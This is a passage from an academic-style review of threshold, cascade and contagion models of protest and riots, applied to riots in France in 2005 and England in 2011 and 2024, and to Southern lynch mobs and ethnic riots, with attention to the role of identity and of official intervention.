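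The objection is much stronger for students who had guessed low. Canen and Chakraborty fitted the students' beliefs with a family of bell-like and lopsided curves in which the mean always lies between the mode and 50%. Any student who guessed above 17% therefore also had a mean above 17%, and the news should have lowered both. Yet these students became more likely to march, and the effect on them was larger than the effect on students who had guessed low.

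A German experiment also found that people treated others' attendance at a protest as a substitute for their own. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne around the climate strike of 20 September 2019. A random part of the sample received information that changed their expectations about how many of the others would go. About 11% took part. Expecting attendance to be one percentage point higher made the average person 0.67 percentage points less likely to go. Canen and Chakraborty argue that, because the researchers did not pay for accurate guesses, we cannot tell whether people reported the turnout they thought most likely (the mode), their mean expectation or something else.

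In another German experiment, a higher turnout forecast made some people less willing to protest and others more willing. For *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 likely protesters before rallies by the far-right party AfD, in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, and the left-wing counter-protests. Each person saw either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout, such as 10,000 or 5,000 in Berlin. The high forecast for their own side made right-wing respondents about 6 percentage points less likely to intend to go, and left-wing respondents about 6 points more likely. Forecasts for the other side made no clear difference. The evidence is mostly about intentions, because few people sent in a photograph to show they had attended.

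Hager and colleagues think the difference was social. The left-wing protests had pop stars and a procession of Berlin's nightclubs, while the right-wing ones had speeches. Left-wing respondents also knew more people who had protested before, and could expect more public approval. The researchers proposed these explanations after the experiment, but a bigger crowd would plausibly improve a street party more than a series of speeches.

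Studies of communication technology fit complementarity better. *Protests* (2024), a later review by Cantoni and colleagues, describes research in which the spread of a social network increased protest in Russia, and mobile phones increased it in Africa during economic downturns. But people also learn from their phones where to meet and what the government has done, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of knowing that others will go.

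None of these experiments studied a riot. Marchers want a political result that everyone will share, which gives them a reason to leave the marching to others, whereas a looter who wants a television gets it only by taking part. Cantoni and colleagues expect people's decisions to protest to be substitutes mainly in long-running movements and in places with some political freedom, and complements in one-off protests that will end with a dictator falling or the movement being crushed. By the review's strict definitions, about 96% of protests worldwide are one-offs and only 0.2% recur on the same date each year, as the Hong Kong march did. The experiments show that complementarity can't be taken for granted. Whether a bigger crowd attracts people depends on what they want from it and what they expect the police to do.

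### When people see only their neighbours

Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone in a crowd can see everyone else, but people who are spread across a city or following events on their phones see only some of the others. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) worked out when one person can set off a very large cascade among people with this limited view.

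In Watts's model, each person watches k neighbours, meaning anyone whose behaviour they notice. Links between people are random, and k can vary from person to person, with an average of z. A person joins when the share of their neighbours who have joined reaches their threshold, and never leaves. At the start, only one person has joined.

If a neighbour of that person has k neighbours in total, they see 1/k of their neighbours acting. They join only if their threshold is no greater than 1/k, and Watts calls people who meet this condition vulnerable. Someone with a threshold of 20% is vulnerable if they have five neighbours or fewer, but not if they have six.

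In a large, sparse random network, the first few participants hardly ever share a neighbour, so almost nobody sees two of them at once. Early in a cascade, therefore, only vulnerable people, those who join after seeing one neighbour join, can pass it on. If they form small, separate groups, the cascade stops at the edge of the group where it began, even if the network as a whole is well connected. A large cascade needs a connected cluster of vulnerable people that spans a sizeable part of the network.

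Whether there is such a cluster depends on how many further people each recruit brings in. Let p(k) be the share of people who have k neighbours. Following a random link is more likely to lead to someone with many links, so the chance of reaching a person with k neighbours is k × p(k) / z. That person is vulnerable with probability F(1/k), the share of people whose thresholds are 1/k or less. If they join, k − 1 other neighbours can see them, not counting the one who recruited them. The average number of new recruits per recruit is therefore

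R = Σ k(k − 1) × F(1/k) × p(k) / z,

where the sum runs over every possible number of neighbours. If R is below 1, cascades from a single person stay small. If R is above 1, a single person has some chance of starting a very large one. This is Watts's cascade condition, and it resembles the rule that an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other.

The table applies the condition to a network in which any two people are equally likely to be linked and everyone has a threshold of 18%, one of Watts's examples. Only people with five or fewer neighbours are vulnerable.

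| Average number of neighbours | Share of people who are vulnerable | New recruits per recruit (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 92% | 1.94 |
| 5 | 62% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.10 |

One person can set off a large cascade only if people have, on average, more than one neighbour but fewer than ten. At an average of one, almost everybody would copy a single participant, but the network is too fragmented for the behaviour to spread far. At an average of ten, the network is connected enough for the behaviour to spread anywhere, but one participant is only a tenth of a typical person's neighbours, too few to make that person join. A dense network can still have a large cascade if enough people act at the start, and the number required grows with the size of the network.

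This resistance depends on people responding to the share of those they see who have joined. If everyone instead joined after seeing two participants, however many bystanders they also saw, more links would make a cascade easier. Watts thought people more naturally base decisions on shares, because one signal matters less to someone who receives many. That seems reasonable for a person judging what is normal, but someone who wants enough rioters around to shield them from the police may care more about the number.

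Once a large cascade has covered the vulnerable cluster, other people begin to see several participants at once, and many of them join too. In Watts's simulations, large cascades generally reached nearly everyone connected to the network. They were extremely rare when the network had almost too many connections for them to happen. In one set of 1,000 trials with 1,000 people, all but one of the cascades stayed small, and the other reached the whole network. Hundreds of small cascades in a row could therefore make such a network look safe.

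Large cascades are possible in more networks when people's thresholds vary more, much as in Granovetter's crowd. Greater variation in how many neighbours people have usually has the opposite effect, because those who are vulnerable only for lack of neighbours also have few people to pass the behaviour on to.

In Watts's model, every neighbour counts equally. Harris and Topaz let some people have more influence than others, and ask whether any group of up to a given size, say five people, could start a cascade. They add up the five strongest influences on each person. If every person's total is below their threshold, no group of five or fewer can recruit anyone else, so no cascade begins.

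### Simple and complex contagion

In real networks, unlike random ones, a person's friends tend to know one another. Damon Centola and Michael Macy showed why this matters in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). In simple contagion, one exposure can be enough, as with a virus or a piece of news, while complex contagion requires exposure to several different sources. People may need several sources when an act is risky, when they doubt the first report of it, or when they would look deviant doing it almost alone.

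In a simple example, people stand in a large ring. Each person can see the two nearest people on either side, and joins once two of those four are taking part. If persons 1 and 2 start, person 3 sees both and joins. Person 4 then sees 2 and 3 and joins, and participation spreads around the ring in both directions.

Replacing the link between persons 1 and 3 with a long one between persons 1 and 50 would make a disease spread faster, because person 50 could catch it at once and start a second outbreak. With complex contagion, person 50 sees only one participant and does nothing. Person 3 now also sees only one, so the behaviour stops on that side and can spread only in the other direction. Replacing the matching link on the other side as well stops it altogether.

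Granovetter had argued earlier that acquaintances are especially useful for spreading information, because they connect people to distant circles. Centola and Macy argue that a single such connection may carry news of a riot without persuading anyone to join. For participation to spread from one group to another, several people in the second group may each need links to several in the first.

Centola later tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He assigned 1,528 people to online networks with the same number of contacts per person, and recorded how many joined a health forum after hearing that their contacts had. On average, about 54% joined in networks where contacts overlapped, against 38% in random ones. Joining a health forum takes little courage, so people may well have a greater need to hear from several contacts before they join something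 dangerous.

### How large a minority can change a convention

A minority that refuses to give way can also change what everybody else does. Centola, Becker and colleagues studied this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the program paired people at random and showed them a picture of a face. Each person proposed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see the whole group, but each group soon settled on one name.

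The researchers then added confederates who always proposed a different name. The old name survived in groups where confederates made up less than about a quarter of the members, but at a quarter or more, most or all of the other members switched. In one case, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

Chance encounters help to explain why a minority can be enough to tip a group. Suppose people use whichever name they met more often in their last 12 rounds. If 15% of the group always uses the new name, an ordinary member has about a 0.07% chance of meeting it in more than half of those rounds. At 25%, the chance is about 1.4%, or 20 times as high. Each person who switches then makes others more likely to meet the new name too. People who remember more rounds are less likely to see such a majority by chance, so the tipping point is not always a quarter.

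The experiment built in complementarity by paying people only when they matched their partners, and neither name was dangerous or wrong. It therefore shows that a tipping point can exist among real people, but it gives no reason to think a riot needs a quarter of the crowd. Researchers have since run similar experiments with committed minorities of AI agents.

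## Do riots spread by people copying one another?

In the naming experiment, the researchers could tell who had influenced whom because they controlled what each person saw. Nobody has that control over a riot, so researchers have to infer influence from police logs, newspapers and interviews. It is easy to confuse the claim that people in a crowd join a riot because others in it have joined, as in Granovetter's model, with the claim that a riot in one place makes riots elsewhere more likely. Either could be true without the other. News of a riot might bring out people in another city who would each have gone out alone, while a riot over a purely local dispute might grow one person at a time as people copy one another.

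### A riot as an epidemic

Burbeck, Raine and Stark (1978), in *The dynamics of riot growth*, examined the timing of incidents in the Los Angeles (1965), Detroit (1967) and Washington (1968) riots. They found a regular pattern in each, compared it to the course of an epidemic, and applied epidemic mathematics to the data. Their study covers how a riot grows within a single city.

In the usual form of such a model, S people might still join and I people are rioting. Rioters go home at a constant rate ω. Everyone who might still join does so at a rate proportional to the number of rioters. Therefore

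rate of change of I = βSI − ωI, and rate of change of S = −βSI.

As in Watts's cascade condition, the riot grows while each participant brings in more than one other person on average, which here means while βS/ω is above 1. If that ratio starts at 2, it falls to 1 once half of the potential rioters have joined, and the riot then shrinks because too few people are left to recruit. This can happen without any police action, and even if those still at home are as willing to join as before.

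Everyone who might join is alike here, unlike in Granovetter's crowd, and even one rioter gives each of them some chance of joining. This is simple contagion, as described in the previous section.

### From one American city to the next

In the early 1970s the sociologist Seymour Spilerman concluded that only two things helped to predict where the American riots of the 1960s broke out: the size of a city's Black population, and whether the city was in the South, where riots were rarer. He looked for contagion between cities and found no significant effect. Myers (2000), in *The Diffusion of Collective Violence*, tested for contagion again using better methods and a fuller list of 752 riots in 313 cities between 1964 and 1971, along with 200 cities that had no riot. He counted only events that involved at least 30 people and some violence or property damage.

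Myers modelled the risk that a given city would riot at a given time as

risk for city n = exp(a·Xₙ + Σ (b·Vₛ + c·Wₙ + d·Zₙₛ)).

X stands for the city's own characteristics, such as its population. The sum runs over the cities that have already rioted. V measures how severe their riots were, W measures how responsive city n is to riots elsewhere, and Z measures how closely city n is linked to each of those cities. If b, c and d were all zero, cities would riot independently of one another.

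Myers scored each riot's severity from its deaths, injuries, arrests, fires and duration, and assumed its influence faded over a week. Each extra point of recent severity raised the risk of a riot elsewhere by about 35%. Cities with small Black populations rioted less often but responded more strongly to riots in other places.

Myers also tested whether television helped riots spread. He drew a 60-mile radius around every city that had a network television station and looked at whether riots spread within these circles. The day after a riot in a city with a station, the risk of a riot in the cities around it was nearly four times as high. After he controlled for distance, severity, season and the number of recent riots, his estimates imply that the risk was about 2.7 times as high. If the rioting city was within the circle but had no station, the risk was only about 1.3 times as high.

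Myers's full model fits the data far better than one with Spilerman's factors alone, scoring 1,438 against 464 on a standard measure of improvement over a model with no factors. Some of that gain comes from terms for the time of year and the total number of riots so far, which would improve the fit if riots clustered for any reason. Myers acknowledged that unmeasured features of the cities could make contagion look stronger than it was. He thought this unlikely to matter much, because many researchers had looked for such features without finding them.

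### London in 2011 and France in 2005

The English riots of August 2011 began in Tottenham, north London, two days after police shot dead a local man, Mark Duggan. About 20,000 people took part over five days. In *A mathematical model of the London riots and their policing* (2013), Davies, Fry and colleagues combined contagious participation with the distances rioters travelled and the deterrent effect of police. Rioters in the model prefer nearby places but will travel further to a large shopping centre, much as shoppers do. The model reproduced the general pattern of the disorder, but because it assumed that participation was contagious, the match shows only that contagion is compatible with what happened.

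Some of the spread in London involved no copying between places. Drury, Stott and colleagues, in *A social identity model of riot diffusion*, cite evidence that some people moved from one riot to the next across north London. Few seem to have crossed the Thames, so the riots south of the river need another explanation.

The French riots of 2005 avoid most of this difficulty, because the rioting spread from place to place even though the rioters stayed in their own neighbourhoods. It began on 27 October in Clichy-sous-Bois, a poor suburb of Paris, after two youths fleeing a police patrol died in an electricity substation. Over three weeks it reached more than 800 municipalities. For *Epidemiological modelling of the 2005 French riots* (2018), Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues obtained the daily police reports for 44 days. They counted each burnt car or stoned fire engine as one event,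 unless the police had logged several together, in which case they counted the group as one event.

Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues modelled the riots in each place as an epidemic linked to the epidemics elsewhere. The chance that somebody joins depends on all the rioting in the country, with nearby events counting for more. In the version for the Paris region, an event one kilometre away has about 4% of the weight of an event in the same municipality, and one ten kilometres away has about 0.8%. These small influences add up when dozens of neighbouring suburbs are rioting. They estimated how many people in each place might join from the number of men aged 16 to 24 who had left school without a diploma.

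The model had eight adjustable numbers and started from a single shock in Clichy-sous-Bois. It produced a wave of rioting that moved around Paris and died out in the wealthier south-west. Among the twelve most active municipalities, the predicted and actual peak dates had a correlation of 0.80. The researchers had no police data for some small municipalities, and the model predicted noticeable rioting in only one of these, Fleury-Mérogis. They searched the press and found that somebody had burnt down a kindergarten there on 6 November.

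Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues then tried a version in which distance made no difference. It fit far worse, because riots peaked everywhere at the same time and their sizes came out wrong. The fit was also worse when people in the model responded to the share of potential rioters who were active instead of the number. This bears on the question Watts's model raised about dense networks. At least in France, the number seems to have mattered more than the share, as it would for people seeking safety from the police.

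An epidemic model worked less well for the 2019 unrest in Santiago, Chile. According to the American Institute of Physics, Carlos Cartes treated districts with a subway connection as closer together. His model reproduced the rioting in the poorest areas but not the very intense riots in better-connected ones. Cartes thinks it needs to include people's movement around the city, which the French model did not need.

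### The same curve without any copying

The rise and fall of incidents in a city, like the umbrellas going up in Weber's street, cannot show that people copied one another. Imagine a town where 1,000 people will riot tonight. In one version of the evening they copy. At any moment, each person still at home joins at an hourly rate equal to the share who have already joined. If half are out by nine o'clock, the share out at time t is

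1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 9))).

In the other version, all 1,000 heard the same infuriating news in the afternoon and nobody pays any attention to anyone else. Some finish work early, some have to put children to bed, some wait until it is properly dark. If their departure times happen to be spread according to the same formula, the result is this:

| Time | Share out, everyone copying | Share out, nobody copying |
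|---|---|---|
| 6 pm | 5% | 5% |
| 7 pm | 12% | 12% |
| 8 pm | 27% | 27% |
| 9 pm | 50% | 50% |
| 10 pm | 73% | 73% |
| 11 pm | 88% | 88% |

Nobody could tell these two evenings apart from the police log, however precise it was. But if the police had quietly sent the first 50 people home at six o'clock, there would have been no riot in the first version and a riot of 950 people in the second.

A shared cause can also look like spread between places. If people in ten cities have the same grievance and hear of the same killing, all ten cities may have riots within days of each other without any of the rioters reacting to the other cities. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues' test with distance removed doesn't rule this out, because it compared contagion that weakens with distance to contagion that doesn't, and both versions include copying. They also showed that even in the quietest départements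 (France's administrative areas) the few incidents bunched together when the wave was due, which rules out a random scatter but not a common cause.

Still, the French data are hard to explain without influence between places. The news from Clichy-sous-Bois was available all over France at once. If each town had responded only to the news, we would expect them to peak at roughly the same time, but the Paris region peaked before most of the country. The contagion model produces this delay without further assumptions. People further away may instead have cared less and been slower to act, but that assumption has to be added to fit the data.

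To separate copying from a shared cause, researchers need something that changes who sees a riot without changing who has a grievance. Myers's work on television stations comes closest, because two towns with similar populations, equally far from a riot, might differ in whether a local station showed it. The comparison is imperfect because cities with stations were also bigger and may have mattered more to their neighbours for other reasons. I still think his result and the French wave together are fairly good evidence that riots make other riots more likely. They are much weaker evidence of what the people who joined were thinking.

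### Who joins, what they attack and where they stop

The social psychologist Stephen Reicher studied a riot that broke out in April 1980 in St Pauls, a poor and ethnically mixed district of Bristol, after police raided a café. Many people joined in when others stoned the police, but when somebody threw a stone at a bus, nobody copied them and people nearby disapproved. The crowd drove the police out of St Pauls and stopped at its edge. Participants told Reicher that they had acted as members of the St Pauls community, against a police force they regarded as an intruder.

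If seeing someone throw a stone were enough to make people throw one, the crowd should have attacked the bus as heavily as the police cars. Reicher concluded that people copied only actions that fitted their shared idea of who they were as a group and what they were there to do. *The evolving normative dimensions of "riot"*, a study of the 2011 riots, states the social identity account in general terms: a shared sense of what is appropriate and possible lets people act together and also limits what they do.

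Drury and colleagues extended the account to explain how riots spread from one place to another. They propose that people may follow a riot elsewhere because they identify with the rioters, or because they share an enemy with them that now looks weak. Identification should spread riots faster, since it takes several riots to show that the police have lost control. This would explain why riots broke out in Brixton, which has a long history of conflict between Black residents and the police, the day after Tottenham, and in Croydon and Clapham the day after that.

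To test the idea, they used interviews that other researchers had conducted within months of the riots. Sixty of the interviewees had taken part in south London.

| | Brixton (19 people) | Croydon (13) | Clapham (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave anger at Duggan's killing as a motive | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Said the killing was not their reason | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Felt empowered by the weakness of the police in earlier riots | 3 | 5 | 12 |

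The differences are in the expected direction, and the contrast between Brixton and Clapham is quite large, but the contrast between Brixton and Croydon rests on a handful of people. Ten of the nineteen people in the Brixton column had also been at Croydon or Clapham, so the columns do not describe separate crowds. The order of the riots may also have a simpler explanation. On the Sunday of the Brixton riot, thousands of people had been in Brixton for Splash, a street festival of African-Caribbean culture. Drury and colleagues think the festival helped people discover that others shared their anger, but it also brought a crowd and extra police to the same place that evening.

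Their interviews explain why people joined more persuasively than why one district rioted before another. Most participants (72%) expressed long-standing hostility to the police, and many spoke of what "we" had suffered. Some members of rival gangs put their feuds aside for a few days. Few of these people sound like Le Bon's hypnotised crowd, although anyone explaining a riot afterwards has a reason to make their part in it sound principled.

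The researchers had no interviews from comparable places that stayed quiet, and those places are important to the argument. The 2011 riots reached Birmingham, Manchester and Liverpool but not Sheffield, Leeds or Glasgow, and the University of Sussex, describing a related project, argues that automatic contagion cannot explain the difference. It can't, but modern epidemic models allow places to differ in how many people might join. Myers also rejected Le Bon's picture of contagion, describing it instead as people watching what others do, judging how it turned out and deciding for themselves.

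### Most people in a violent crowd do not fight

The sociologist Randall Collins argued in his book *Violence* (2008) that in almost every riot only some of the crowd is violent, which both accounts can obscure. In photographs and descriptions of riots, he kept finding a small cluster of people at the front throwing things or hitting someone, and a much larger number behind them who shouted, watched or stood about. Collins thought that most people find face-to-face violence very hard, even when they are angry and have the opportunity, and that the few who manage it depend on the attention and encouragement of the rest.

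A person's threshold for turning up may therefore be much lower than their threshold for throwing a stone. Someone who joins once 50 people are on the street may never do more than film the riot on their phone, but their presence still gives the stone-throwers more safety in numbers. A model with one threshold per person leaves out these different roles.

Collins's observation also complicates the French evidence. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues had no count of rioters, so they assumed that the number of incidents was proportional to the number of people rioting. But if a few people commit most of the acts, incidents could double because the same thirty youths burnt twice as many cars, and the curve would rise as if more people had joined.

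### Can thresholds absorb identity?

A modeller can accept nearly everything Reicher found by treating identity as one of the things that set a person's threshold. A young man in St Pauls may stone a police car once five others have joined in, but he would not stone a bus however many others did. He may also count only the people he regards as his own, so a hundred football supporters fighting in the next street would not make him more likely to join in. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues say their model could be adapted in a similar way, by making the influence between two places depend on cultural or ethnic similarity as well as distance.

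This reply is reasonable, and it makes the two accounts compatible. But it adds to the old problem that thresholds inferred after the event can fit any outcome. If a town riots, we can say that its people identified with the first rioters, and if it stays quiet, we can say that they didn't. If each target has its own threshold, the model can also fit any pattern of damage.

Something like this happened in the French study. Three départements did not fit the model, so the researchers gave each its own level of susceptibility, which improved the result, and then looked for reasons. In Seine-Saint-Denis, where the riots began and which had more rioting than the model predicted, residents take pride in a common identity as people of the "neuf-trois", after the département's number, 93. Around Marseille, which had less rioting than predicted, people may think of themselves as Marseillais first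 and French second. Both explanations are plausible, but if Marseille had had more rioting than predicted, its strong local identity could easily have been used to explain why its youth were quick to act. The researchers said they had no explanation for the third département, Pas-de-Calais.

The social identity account has the same weakness when researchers infer the identity from what the rioters did or later said. A fair test would have to begin before the next wave of riots, with surveys in towns that might or might not take part. Researchers could ask how close residents feel to people in other towns, how much they distrust the police and which targets they would consider legitimate. They could then predict which towns will follow a riot elsewhere and what the crowds will attack. Dozier's study of Korean villages came close to such a test for family planning, but no study reviewed here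 has done one for riots.

### England in 2024

The causes are hard to separate in practice, as the riots in England in the summer of 2024 show. On 29 July a 17-year-old killed three children at a dance class in Southport. False claims that he was a Muslim migrant spread online within hours, and over the following week crowds in many towns attacked mosques, police and hotels that housed asylum seekers. The Institute of Race Relations' *In racism's echo chamber* (2026) calls the riots the most widespread anti-migrant and Islamophobic violence ever in England.

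In the 2024 UK riots, people all over the country read the same false story. *When Lies Go Viral. Social Media and the 2024 UK Riots* describes a loop in which online falsehoods set off violence, and people then posted footage of the violence as proof that the falsehoods were true. If that is right, shared news and copying overlap as explanations, because footage of one riot became part of the news that reached the next town. The study can trace the order of events from its 40 published sources, such as journalism and official reports, but it cannot show how many people would have gone out if they had seen the false story without the footage.

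The places where people rioted also had much in common beforehand. Harding (2024) found unrest in seven of the ten most deprived areas in England, including Hartlepool, Hull and Middlesbrough. That is a far higher proportion than in the country as a whole, but these towns also had cheap hotels, which the previous government had used to house asylum seekers. The riots might therefore have happened where they did because of poverty, because the targets were there, or because people copied rioters in neighbouring towns. The Institute of Race Relations complains that the government never properly considered whether deprivation was a cause.

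In *Reading the 2024 riots*, Newburn (2024) argued for an official inquiry and stressed how much these riots differed from those of 2011, when he had led the interviews that Drury and colleagues later used. Deprivation was associated with rioting in France in 2005, London in 2011 and England in 2024. But the rioters of 2011 mostly saw the police as their enemy, while those of 2024 targeted Muslims and asylum seekers. Knowing only how poor each district was could have helped predict where riots might break out, but not who would attack whom.

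## How leaderless were lynchings and ethnic riots?

Granovetter thought his model might fit lynch mobs, but he had no data on them. Researchers have since compiled detailed inventories of lynchings in the American South and of ethnic riots in many countries. Much of what they found concerns people outside the mob, such as sheriffs, jurors, editors and governors.

### Four kinds of lynch mob

A lynching does not need a large crowd. Most inventories use the NAACP's definition, under which three or more people must have illegally killed someone in the name of justice or tradition. *Lynching in the New South* (Brundage, 1993) distinguishes four types of mob in Georgia and Virginia between 1880 and 1930. Private mobs were small groups of relatives or friends avenging a real or alleged wrong against one of them. Terrorist mobs were also small, but they used killings and threats to intimidate Black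 residents or drive them out, with little pretence of punishing a crime. Posses went looking for a suspect and killed him instead of arresting him. Mass mobs had more than 50 members, and some had thousands.

The two smaller types overlap a good deal, as do the two larger ones, so Smångs (2016) sorted 598 lynchings in Georgia and Louisiana into just two groups, private and public, in *Modernization and Lynching in the New South*. His companion article, *Doing Violence, Making Race* (2016), connects the public lynchings, but not the private ones, with the racial divisions that the Democratic Party was promoting at the time. Smångs told Fordham University that newspaper editors and others sometimes praised townspeople for doing their civic duty by taking part.

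Thresholds explain little about private lynchings, because a group of brothers and friends may agree beforehand what they will do. They may explain more about public lynchings, since many people in those crowds would probably not have killed anyone alone. But some of the largest crowds had advance notice. In 1899 about 2,000 people watched a mob torture and kill Sam Hose near Newnan, Georgia, and many of them had come from Atlanta on two special trains after hearing of his capture, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia. Those passengers were not drawn in one at a time by watching others join. After a mob seized Claude Neal from an Alabama jail in 1934, radio stations announced where it planned to take him. The mob killed him in Florida.

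A lynching announced in advance did not necessarily have a commander either. *Penal Excess and Surplus Meaning* (Garland, 2005) describes ringleaders who had to win the crowd's support and sometimes failed. They copied the forms of a public execution, such as having the victim of the alleged crime identify the suspect, so that the killing would look like the community's justice instead of their own revenge.

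Some mobs did come close to Granovetter's leaderless crowd. In *The Mob Still Rides*, a pamphlet on the 84 lynchings of 1931 to 1935, the sociologist Arthur Raper writes that in districts where prominent residents still approved of lynching, the mob was usually small and orderly, and they often led it. Where they disapproved, the mob might consist of hundreds or thousands of excited people with no recognised leader, who milled about until some trivial event set them off. Raper gives no counts to support this, and the killing of Sam Hose shows that a large crowd could also gather with considerable public approval. But if he was broadly right, leaderless mobs were more typical of places where respectable people had stopped taking part.

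### What the authorities allowed

Lynchers had little reason to fear the law. Of the 84 lynchings that Raper reviewed, 13 led to arrests, seven to indictments and three to convictions. Mobs took 13 of the 20 people they killed in 1935 from officers' custody. In Oxford, Mississippi, a judge had ordered extra guards for a Black defendant, Elwood Higginbotham, but a mob took him from the jail while the jury was deliberating. The officers said they had been too surprised to identify anyone. Near Tuscaloosa, Alabama, a man lynchers had left for dead swore that the three deputies guarding him had taken part.

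The state's weakness only partly explains this. Garland argues that local norms suspended the law in these cases, because officers, witnesses and jurors all acted as though the killing were legitimate. Sheriffs also had more ordinary reasons not to oppose the mob. They had friends in it, opposing it could be dangerous, and its members could vote in the next election, while most Black residents could not.

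Experienced lynchers could make a mob more dangerous without commanding it. In 1935, two men demanded the jail keys from the sheriff of Pike County, Mississippi. One was a relative of a white man the prisoner had wounded, and the other was what Raper calls "a sort of professional lyncher", who collected souvenirs of earlier killings. The sheriff refused, and officers drove the prisoner out of the county soon after sunrise. Half an hour after their car passed, men blocked the road at several points. The sheriff had recently talked another mob out of taking a prisoner, but he doubted he could have done so if the professional lyncher had been there.

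### Why some mobs failed

Inventories of completed lynchings leave out mobs that were stopped. Hagen, Makovi and Bearman (2013), in *Averted Lynching*, searched digitised newspapers from 1882 to 1930 for both completed and averted lynchings in Georgia, Mississippi and North Carolina. They found 695 cases in which a white mob killed at least one Black victim and 331 in which a mob formed but failed.

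The same team later added cases in which people had good reason to expect a mob. Makovi, Hagen and Bearman (2016), in *The Course of Law*, split each lynching into three stages: a mob forms, somebody does or does not intervene, and the intervention works or fails. The share of mobs that kill is therefore

share nobody opposes + (share somebody opposes × chance that the opposition fails).

Across the three states, nobody intervened in 45% of cases. Somebody did in the other 55%, and failed about 16% of the time. The victim therefore died in about 54% of cases (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.16), mostly because nobody tried to save them.

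| | Mobs formed or expected | Somebody intervened | Intervention succeeded | Mob killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 673 | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| Mississippi | 435 | 35% | 24% | 76% |
| North Carolina | 169 | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The percentages in the table are shares of the mobs in the first column. If people in Mississippi had intervened as often as people in North Carolina, and had succeeded as often as those who did intervene in Mississippi, the state's mobs would have killed in about 45% of cases instead of 76%. That probably overstates the difference more intervention would have made, since Mississippi's sheriffs may have acted only when they expected to succeed.

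Mobs formed more often in counties that grew more cotton, but cotton had no clear effect on whether anyone intervened to stop them or whether the intervention worked. Politics was linked to both mob formation and intervention. Hagen and colleagues used the Republican vote to measure opposition to the Democrats, who ran on white supremacy. In the quarter of counties where that vote was highest, they estimate that completed lynchings were 68% less frequent and mobs of any kind about 45% less frequent, after allowing for cotton, population and earlier mobs. These are associations, and the Republican vote partly reflects how many Black citizens could still vote.

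James Vardaman's career shows how official tolerance of lynching could change. Campaigning for governor of Mississippi in 1903, he told voters he would lead a lynch mob as a private citizen but send troops against one as governor. Two months after taking office, he rushed by special train to Batesville, where he and the state militia reached a Black prisoner, Albert Baldwin, before the mob did. A court sentenced Baldwin to hang that April.

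Makovi and colleagues argue that Southern politicians encouraged racial violence while they were working to take the vote from Black citizens, but wanted the state to control the use of force once they had secured white rule by law. After disenfranchisement, mobs formed less often and officials intervened more.

The method of intervention also mattered. The odds of success were nearly twice as high when officials used indirect means, such as moving the prisoner to a distant jail, and about three-quarters lower when they confronted the mob directly. Officials probably confronted mobs mainly when safer options had run out, so the comparison exaggerates how badly confrontation worked. Moving the prisoner could stop a mob without making anyone in it less willing to kill, which supports Granovetter's warning about inferring people's dispositions from the outcome. Makovi and colleagues cite this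 warning in arguing for the study of failed mobs.

### Did larger mobs become crueller?

In 1986, the psychologist Brian Mullen revived the idea that people lose their restraint in a crowd. He argued that as lynchers come to outnumber their victims, they pay less attention to themselves and to their own standards. He measured how outnumbered the victims were by dividing their number by the total number of lynchers and victims. With one victim, the ratio is 0.1 for nine lynchers and 0.001 for 999. Mullen found that killings tended to be crueller when the ratio was lower.

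In *Without Mercy*, Leader, Mullen and Abrams (2007) tested this again on 60 newspaper reports. They scored each lynching's cruelty by giving one point for each of five kinds of violence and up to three more for how long it lasted. The correlation between the ratio and cruelty was −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. In a separate set of 22 photographs, it was −0.68. But in the newspaper reports, the seriousness of the alleged crime predicted cruelty about as well as the ratio did. Reporters were also poor judges of crowd size, and a photograph may leave out much of a crowd.

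The method of killing may also have affected the size of the crowd, since an advertised torture could attract more spectators than a quick hanging. The passengers on the trains to Newnan can hardly have caused the killing, because others had planned it before the trains left.

*Predicting Lynching Atrocity*, a later study of 410 lynchings in Georgia, also found more cruelty in larger crowds. Its results fit Mullen's explanation less well than the idea that people followed norms for how to act in that situation. Garland goes further and regards the torture as a deliberate revival of old punishments, meant to degrade the victim and assert white supremacy. Both explanations are close to the social identity account of riots. The correlation between crowd size and cruelty is fairly consistent, but it is weak evidence that the crowd itself made people cruel.

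### Ethnic riots: rumour, specialists and police

In *Collective Violence as Social Control* (1996), the historian Roberta Senechal de la Roche classed both lynching and rioting as violence with little organisation. She distinguished lynchers, who punish a particular person for an alleged offence, from rioters, who hold a whole group responsible and attack any of its members. She expected both to be more likely when attackers and victims are socially distant.

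Donald Horowitz's *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001) gives the fullest account of how such attacks develop. It draws on about 150 riots in some 50 countries and on cases where little or no violence broke out. A riot typically begins with an event, such as a procession, a killing or an election result, that people see as a threat or an insult from the other group. Rumours then spread that the other side has committed some outrage or is about to attack, which makes aggression feel like self-defence. The killing often starts after a lull of hours or days.

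Horowitz describes rioters as angry but careful. They tend to attack where they outnumber their victims and when they believe the police will stand aside or sympathise. He accepts that riots can involve some planning, but doubts that organisers could produce one without widespread hostility and a sense that violence is justified.

The political scientist Paul Brass put much more weight on the organisers. In *The Production of Hindu-Muslim Violence in Contemporary India* (2003), based on decades of research in Aligarh, he argued that quarrels which might start a riot happen constantly and mostly come to nothing, but that in riot-prone towns a network of people is ready to make use of them. "Fire tenders" keep old grievances alive, "conversion specialists" decide when to turn a quarrel into a riot, and others recruit fighters or spread rumours. Brass called such a network an institutionalised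 riot system. It can work without a single commander because its members know their roles. Afterwards, he argued, politicians and journalists call the riot spontaneous, which spreads the blame so widely that nobody has to answer for it.

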